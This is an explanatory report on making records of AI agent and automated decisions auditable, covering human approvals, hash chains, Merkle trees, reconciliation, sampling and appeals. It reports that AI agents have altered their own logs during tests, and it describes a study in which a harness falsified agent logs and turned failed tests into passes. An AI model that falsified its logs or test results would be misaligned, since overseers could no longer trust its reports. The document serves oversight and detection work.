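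Turning off the random choice doesn't guarantee the same output, because computers round numbers as they calculate. If a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and it does the same when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Different chips, or the same chip under a different load, may add the numbers inside a model in a different order. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied, and everything after that word may then change.

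A reviewer may be unable to rerun an action because the provider has retired that version of the model. Even with the right version, an agent that looks something up in a mailbox or on a website may find different information by the time of the review. A useful rerun therefore needs the full input, the prompt, the settings, the exact model version and whatever the agent's tools returned at the time of the action.

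Brandes's question about repeating a decision allows for decisions that nobody can repeat. Recording that fact and the reason for it is much better than leaving the reviewer to find out.

### What an approval shows

J. Patel's name in the kettle record proves that someone using Patel's account clicked "approve", but not that Patel read the letter or did more than adopt the system's output. Brandes cites Cobbe's suggestion that the law may need a way for officials to show that they didn't simply adopt an automated system's output.

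The time Patel spent on the letter helps show whether Patel read it. If the letter has 200 words and Patel reads four words a second, reading it takes 50 seconds. An approval after three seconds shows that Patel didn't read the letter, unless the system had already shown it on an earlier screen. An approval after 95 seconds shows only that the letter was open long enough to read, since Patel may have been doing something else.

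The record should also preserve what was on Patel's screen. If Patel saw the letter and the arrival date but not the posting date, careful reading wouldn't have revealed the problem. The record must also tie the approval to the exact version of the letter Patel saw. Otherwise the software could revise the letter afterward, and the record would show the unseen changes as approved by a human.

A person's change to a draft is better evidence that they reviewed it than approval alone. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) shows an activity log from an illustrative email agent, which writes a draft and then waits for approval. The person tells it to change the event date to 31 October, and the agent writes the email again. Someone who corrects a date has almost certainly looked at the draft, or at least knows what should be in it.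 The displayed entries don't include the draft, so a reviewer would need another record to see what the person corrected.

The settings in the same log name the initiator as the approver, so whoever requested the email also approves it. This is sensible for catching a wrong date, since the initiator knows the right one, but much less useful for catching an email the initiator shouldn't have requested. A record should therefore show whether the approver also started the task.

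A lack of edits is harder to interpret. If Patel approves 400 letters in a row without editing any, either the drafts are excellent or Patel isn't reading them. The shop could find out by adding 20 test letters with obvious mistakes to the queue and making sure the system never sends them. Patel's other approvals deserve some trust if Patel catches 19 of the test letters, but very little if Patel catches three.

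Patel may not be at fault if the shop expects 120 approvals an hour, because that leaves 30 seconds for a letter that takes 50 seconds to read. The record should include the size of the queue and any approval target, so that a reviewer can see whether the shop gave Patel enough time to read the letters.

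## How to show that the records are complete and true

A shop could fill in every field of the kettle record and still mislead a reviewer. Someone might have changed the arrival date after the customer complained. The shop might have no record of the letters that would embarrass it most. Or the software might have recorded an approval that J. Patel never gave.

Each of these faults affects a different property. *Integrity* means nobody has changed the stored records since the software wrote them. *Completeness* means every action that should have a record has one. *Fidelity* means each record describes its decision truthfully.

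Cryptography can show integrity with very little effort. To check completeness, a reviewer needs a second set of records from another writer. Fidelity usually takes the most work to check, because someone has to compare individual records with other evidence of what happened. Brandes's invented record of a unanimous vote passed every automatic check, although the vote had been split.

### A chain of three entries

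In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows an invented mail log, with each hash shortened to four characters. (A real one usually has 64.)

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14, message 2093 quarantined | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:15, message 2094 deleted | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | 10:17, message 2095 delivered | b04a | 52f9 |

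Suppose the sender of message 2094 complains, and an administrator changes "deleted" in entry 2 to "delivered". The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, e3d6, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b04a. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Sharif's log format for agents works this way, and its checking procedure also confirms that no entry has an earlier time than the one before it.

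The administrator can hide the change by writing e3d6 into entry 3. This changes the hash of entry 3 from 52f9 to perhaps 90ab, but no later entry contains the old hash. The forged chain is now as consistent as the original. In a longer log, the administrator would have to recompute every later entry, which takes an ordinary computer very little time.

The operator therefore needs to send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If the auditor received 52f9 at 10:20, a log whose third entry has the hash 90ab can't be the original. The auditor can also detect that an administrator has removed entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain but it ends in b04a instead of 52f9. The hash fits in a one-line email, and the auditor can't learn from it what the messages contained.

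Sharif recommends storing a hash of each agent session in a separate system that only allows additions. This is good advice, but it wouldn't help much if both systems had the same administrator password. The reviewer should also get the hash directly from whoever holds it, because an operator that has forged the log can just as easily forge a copy of the auditor's email.

The hash protects only entries written before the operator lodged it. An operator that lodges a hash every midnight can still alter the record of a 10:15 a.m. deletion until midnight that day. A daily hash is probably good enough for a mail filter, since most complaints arrive after it has been lodged. An agent that can transfer money may need a new hash every few minutes.

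Privacy law can require an operator to delete an entry, which would normally break the chain. The March version of Sharif's format replaces the entry with a placeholder that keeps the original's hash, so a checker can still accept the link to the next entry. But an operator could also remove an embarrassing entry this way and give privacy as the reason. It seems safer to store personal text elsewhere and include only its hash in the chain. The operator can then delete the text without changing the entry.

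### Finding one record among ten million

Suppose a supplier wants proof that the log contains an entry for the deletion of its complaint. With a hash chain, the supplier would need every entry from that one to the latest lodged hash, which could include millions of entries about other people's mail.

A *Merkle tree* avoids the problem. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains, called the *root*. With four entries, A, B, C and D, it computes four hashes, then one from the hashes of A and B and one from the hashes of C and D, and finally the root from those two.

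To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends entry C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B to the supplier. The supplier computes the hash of C and combines it with the hash of D. The supplier then combines the result with the joint hash of A and B, which should give the root that the auditor holds. The supplier never sees the other three entries.

Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of records it can cover. A proof of 23 hashes is enough for 2²³ records, or about 8.4 million, and a proof of 24 is enough for about 16.8 million. Proving that one record is among 10 million therefore takes at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

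Public logs of website certificates use these trees. A certificate is a digital document that helps a browser check that it has reached the real site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) also describes a proof that a later tree contains all of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. For 10 million entries, this proof takes at most 25 hashes. An auditor who kept Monday's root could use the proof on Friday to check that the operator had only added entries since then, without reading any of them.

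Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log. A mail operator could show the auditor a tree that contains the deletion and the supplier one that doesn't. Both trees would pass every check until the auditor and the supplier compared roots. Publishing each root is therefore better than sending it privately to one person. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* points out that if the operator also signs the roots, it can't later deny having issued two different ones.

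### An action that never reached the log

Suppose the filter deletes message 2096 and crashes before it writes the log entry. After restarting, it deletes message 2101 and logs that as entry 4. The chain has no gap, because the software numbers and links entries only when it writes them. Every hash is correct, and the auditor's copy matches the log.

Zhao proves that no improvement to the operator's own log can show that the log is complete. Suppose an agent sent two emails, each with a person's approval, and logged both. If it had also sent a third email without approval and not logged it, the log would be the same. A reviewer who reads only the log therefore has to reach the same verdict in both cases. "A person approved every email" would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, so the reviewer can only conclude that the log doesn't settle the question.

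Signatures and lodged hashes can't show that a record is complete, because they cover only the entries that exist. This problem arises whenever the organisation under review is the only one writing the record and could have left something out, deliberately or by accident.

One proven violation, like the unapproved email in the earlier example, is enough to disprove such a claim. To support the claim, the reviewer has to account for every email, for instance with the log of a mail gateway that all external email must pass through.

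Even then, a missing entry may not prove much. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, the agent's signed log lists three external emails and passes every check, but the gateway's log lists four. The fourth came from the agent's account, but a person could also have used that account, so the reviewer doesn't yet know whether the agent broke the rule.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this problem on real software. They added a hash chain to one *harness*, the program that runs an agent's tools and usually writes its log, and then made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A separate log of the traffic between the harness and the model exposed every falsification.

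They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects some replies, such as those in which a model calls several tools at once. It records neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, and the resulting logs looked orderly and complete.

Reading such logs more carefully doesn't help much. The researchers altered each of 115 logs in one place and showed the altered logs, separately from the originals, to three AI models and a panel of people.

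| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Unaltered logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Newer models may well do better, but no reader can compare a log with events it omits. The researchers compared logs from another set of runs with the separate traffic log, using rules they had fixed beforehand. They found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so an agent that works for days could be harder to check.

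This separate log is rare. Dai and colleagues had language models inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. AI agents have altered their own logs during tests, so the system that takes the actions should never be the only one recording them.

A stronger remedy would be for the mail server to refuse to delete a message until the log has confirmed an entry for the deletion. Laurie and colleagues describe a similar long-term plan for website certificates, in which browsers would refuse any certificate that isn't in a log. That would force the companies that issue certificates to log them all. The mail server's check would slow the agent down slightly and stop it from deleting mail when the log is unavailable. It also works only if the agent has no other way to delete mail.

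### Matching accepted messages with their outcomes

Most operators don't have such a lock, but they can compare two sets of records after the fact. Accountants call this *reconciliation*. For a mail filter, every message that the server accepts needs an outcome. In this invented day, the server accepted 10,000 messages, counting one for each recipient:

| Outcome | Messages |
|---|---|
| Delivered to the inbox | 7,412 |
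| Sent to the junk folder | 1,306 |
| Quarantined | 885 |
| Deleted | 371 |
| Still waiting | 11 |
| **Total** | **9,985** |
| **No recorded outcome** | **15** |

Counting recipients instead of emails matters because the filter may deliver one person's copy and delete another's. The operator also has to count only each recipient's first outcome, or a message that someone releases from quarantine will be counted twice.

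Totals can agree by accident. If the filter had lost those 15 messages and logged 15 others twice, the outcomes would have added up to exactly 10,000. The operator therefore needs to match individual message numbers in both directions. An accepted message without an outcome may be lost, while an outcome without an accepted message could be a duplicate, an invented entry, or a sign that mail is arriving by a route nobody counted.

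Whoever runs the mail server should hold the count of accepted messages, and someone else should hold the filter's count of outcomes. Senders also have their own logs, such as the court clerk's log that decided the Florida case. An auditor can also run a test by sending 200 numbered messages from outside accounts and asking the operator what happened to each one. The auditor knows the correct total without relying on either of the operator's logs.

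This comparison covers a message only until it reaches the mailbox. If an agent then deletes the message, the filter's records will still balance, so the operator needs to match the agent's log against the mailbox's own record of deletions in the same way.

### Matching restricted posts with notices

A platform can compare the posts it has restricted with the notices it has sent. Suppose it restricted 50,000 posts in a day and sent 46,100 notices. If 3,400 of the restricted posts were bulk advertising, which EU law exempts from notices, the platform still has to explain 500 missing notices. Mismatches between platforms' public reports and the EU database show that such gaps can reach millions.

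The platform should take the first number from the system that displays posts, not from its moderation tool. If an employee hides a post with another tool, the moderation log won't include it, but the display system must have the post marked as hidden, or users would still see it.

Both numbers still come from the platform. Users hold the notices, so a reviewer could choose 100 hidden posts at random and ask their authors whether they received one. Researchers could also save the addresses of 5,000 public posts, check a week later which have disappeared, and ask the platform to explain each disappearance. Authors will have deleted many of these posts themselves, but the platform would also have to explain any that its moderation log leaves out.

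This method misses posts that the platform merely shows to fewer people. A regulator would need access to the ranking system to count those restrictions.

### Matching documents with generation records

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to write letters, and a printing company posts them. In one month the printer charges for 12,000 letters, but the office's log contains only 11,940 generated letters marked as sent. Staff may have typed the other 60 themselves, or someone may have used a tool that doesn't write to the log, in which case the office has no record of how those letters were generated.

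If typed letters have no record, the office can't tell which explanation is right. It should therefore number every outgoing letter, whether a person or a model wrote it, and record the method used. The 60 letters would then stand out because they have no entry.

A generation record without a matching letter is usually harmless, because people discard drafts. But a sudden increase in such records is worth investigating, because staff may be copying drafts into emails and sending the text out of the office without printing it.

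The printing company is well placed to count the letters because it charges for each one. For police reports, the prosecutor or court can count the reports it received, and the supplier of the drafting tool can count the drafts the tool produced. The model provider's bill gives another rough check on use, although one letter may take several requests to the model.

### When both records are wrong

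Two records provide little protection if one person can change both, or if the people who keep them agree to hide something. An operator can make such an agreement harder by having each team send the auditor its daily total and the latest hash before it sees the other team's total, so that neither can adjust its number to match.

An honest mistake can affect both records too. Suppose the mail server and the filter both take their counts from the same mail queue, and a fault loses 40 messages before they reach it. The counts will agree, but both will be 40 too low. A record made before that point, such as the sender's log, is a better second record. Before relying on two records, a reviewer should ask where each system gets its data.

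Dai and colleagues built an example in which two records contained the same error. They made a harness change a failed software test into a pass before the result reached either the model or the log. The traffic log also contained the false result, because the harness had sent that result to the model. But another part of the separate record had stored whether each program succeeded or failed when it ran. This exposed the false pass in all 11 runs where the harness had a failed result to change.

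An operator could also rewrite the traffic log itself. In one set of runs, the model provider had kept copies of all 708 requests and replies, and every copy matched the traffic log exactly. These copies are a useful independent check on the log, but the provider won't have them if the customer has a zero-retention contract.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), the May version of their design, divides the record-keeping among the user, the agent and the outside services the agent contacts. Each service records the request it received rather than the agent's description of it. According to the draft, the design fails if all these parties collude or if a service refuses to record what happened. Adding a third or fourth log makes collusion less likely but does not rule it out.

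### Checking a sample

Reconciliation can't show whether the filter should have deleted those 371 messages. If the operator has kept copies, someone can read a random sample to estimate the error rate.

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A higher error rate would make the result even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%.

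If a system takes 10,000 actions a day, an upper limit of 1% on the error rate still allows about 100 errors a day. A larger sample lowers the limit slowly. If the reviewer finds no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked, so lowering it to 0.1%, or 10 errors a day, would take about 3,000 cases.

The reviewer also needs a sample of items that the system left alone. Imagine a platform that receives a million posts a day and removes 10,000 of them. A reviewer checks 300 from each group:

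| Group | Posts a day | Errors in 300 | Estimated errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 10,000 | 6 | 200 |
| Left up | 990,000 | 3 | 9,900 |

The posts left up have a lower error rate than the removed posts, but they contain about 50 times as many errors. A platform that checked only its removals would count 200 errors a day and miss nearly all of its errors.

The larger estimate is very rough. Three errors in 300 are consistent with an error rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 2,000 to 29,000 missed posts a day. If the reviewer checked 3,000 posts and found 30 errors, the range would shrink to about 6,700 to 14,100 a day.

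A mail operator can sample delivered messages in the same way, though someone then has to read ordinary staff mail. The operator could instead ask recipients to judge a few of their own messages. For generated reports, a reviewer can check 300 random statements against the recording to find false ones. To find omissions, the reviewer has to take 300 random facts from the recording and check whether each one belongs in the report and, if so, whether it is there.

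The results also depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. If a reviewer misses half of all errors and finds none in a sample of 300, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, rather than 1%. Showing the reviewer the system's decision probably makes this worse, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. The operator can have two people judge some of the cases separately and see how often they disagree.

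The sample has to come from the reconciled list, because the 15 messages with no recorded outcome aren't in the filter's log and any sample from that log would miss them. Someone outside the operator should choose the cases, and only after the operator has lodged its hash. Otherwise the operator could correct the 300 records it knows the reviewer will see.

A result applies only to the period and version that the reviewer sampled. If the operator changes the threshold in June, a sample from May that showed no problems is weak evidence about July.

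### Why appeals give the wrong error rate

Counting successful appeals takes much less work than checking a sample, but the people who appeal aren't a random selection. Suppose a platform takes down 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, an error rate of 5%. Of the 500 users whose posts were wrongly removed, 10% appeal, or 50 people. Of the other 9,500 users, 2% appeal, or 190 people.

If the platform judges every appeal correctly and restores 50 posts, it can report that it reversed 21% of appealed decisions or 0.5% of all decisions. The first number is about four times the true error rate, and the second is a tenth of it. The appeals alone don't show where the true rate lies between these numbers. Anthropic's published figures on reversed bans leave the same uncertainty.

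The numbers can also change when the error rate doesn't. If the platform adds a clearer appeal button and twice as many people use it, the number of reversals will double, and moderation will look less accurate even though only the appeals process has changed. People who don't speak the platform's main language well may appeal less often, so its mistakes against them would be the least visible.

Appeals also leave out most posts that stayed up by mistake, because the people who wrote them have no reason to complain and the people harmed by them may not know that they can.

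Appeals are still worth reading because they can reveal a kind of mistake that nobody thought to look for. For example, a museum's appeal could show that a classifier never receives captions. The platform could then search for other posts with the same problem, including those whose authors never appealed.

### When people adjust the records

Employees write many of these records or decide what goes in them. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, asked 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems how record-keeping had affected their organisations. Fifty-eight said it had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Respondents said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details and more serious about documentation.

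But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues say employees might also adjust the times and contents of records, put events in a more favourable category, leave information out, or falsify it.

That list describes possible behaviour, and the survey didn't measure how many organisations had falsified records. The figure of 23 includes milder forms of resistance and people who evaded the system because they found the technology hard to use. The respondents came from an online recruitment service, and most had no more than five years' experience. They may have been unaware of colleagues who evaded record-keeping successfully, so 23 could well be too low.

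A lodged hash would reveal the mass changes if the original entries were in the log before the hash was sent. The auditor could hash the same records again on the day of the audit and see that the two hashes didn't match. Unannounced audits would also help, because the employees in that account evidently knew when to make the changes.

Neither measure works when an entry is false from the start. Suppose a moderator gets a smaller bonus if too many decisions are reversed on appeal. When the museum wins its appeal, the moderator can record the reason for the reversal as "new information" instead of "our mistake". Nobody has altered the entry and no entry is missing, but the platform's count of its errors is too low.

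This incentive may be common. In the survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some described colleagues who had become less active or depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". To keep records accurate, an operator should probably not base bonuses on individual audit results, except in cases of deliberate deception. It can also have someone who didn't make the decision choose the reason for each reversal.
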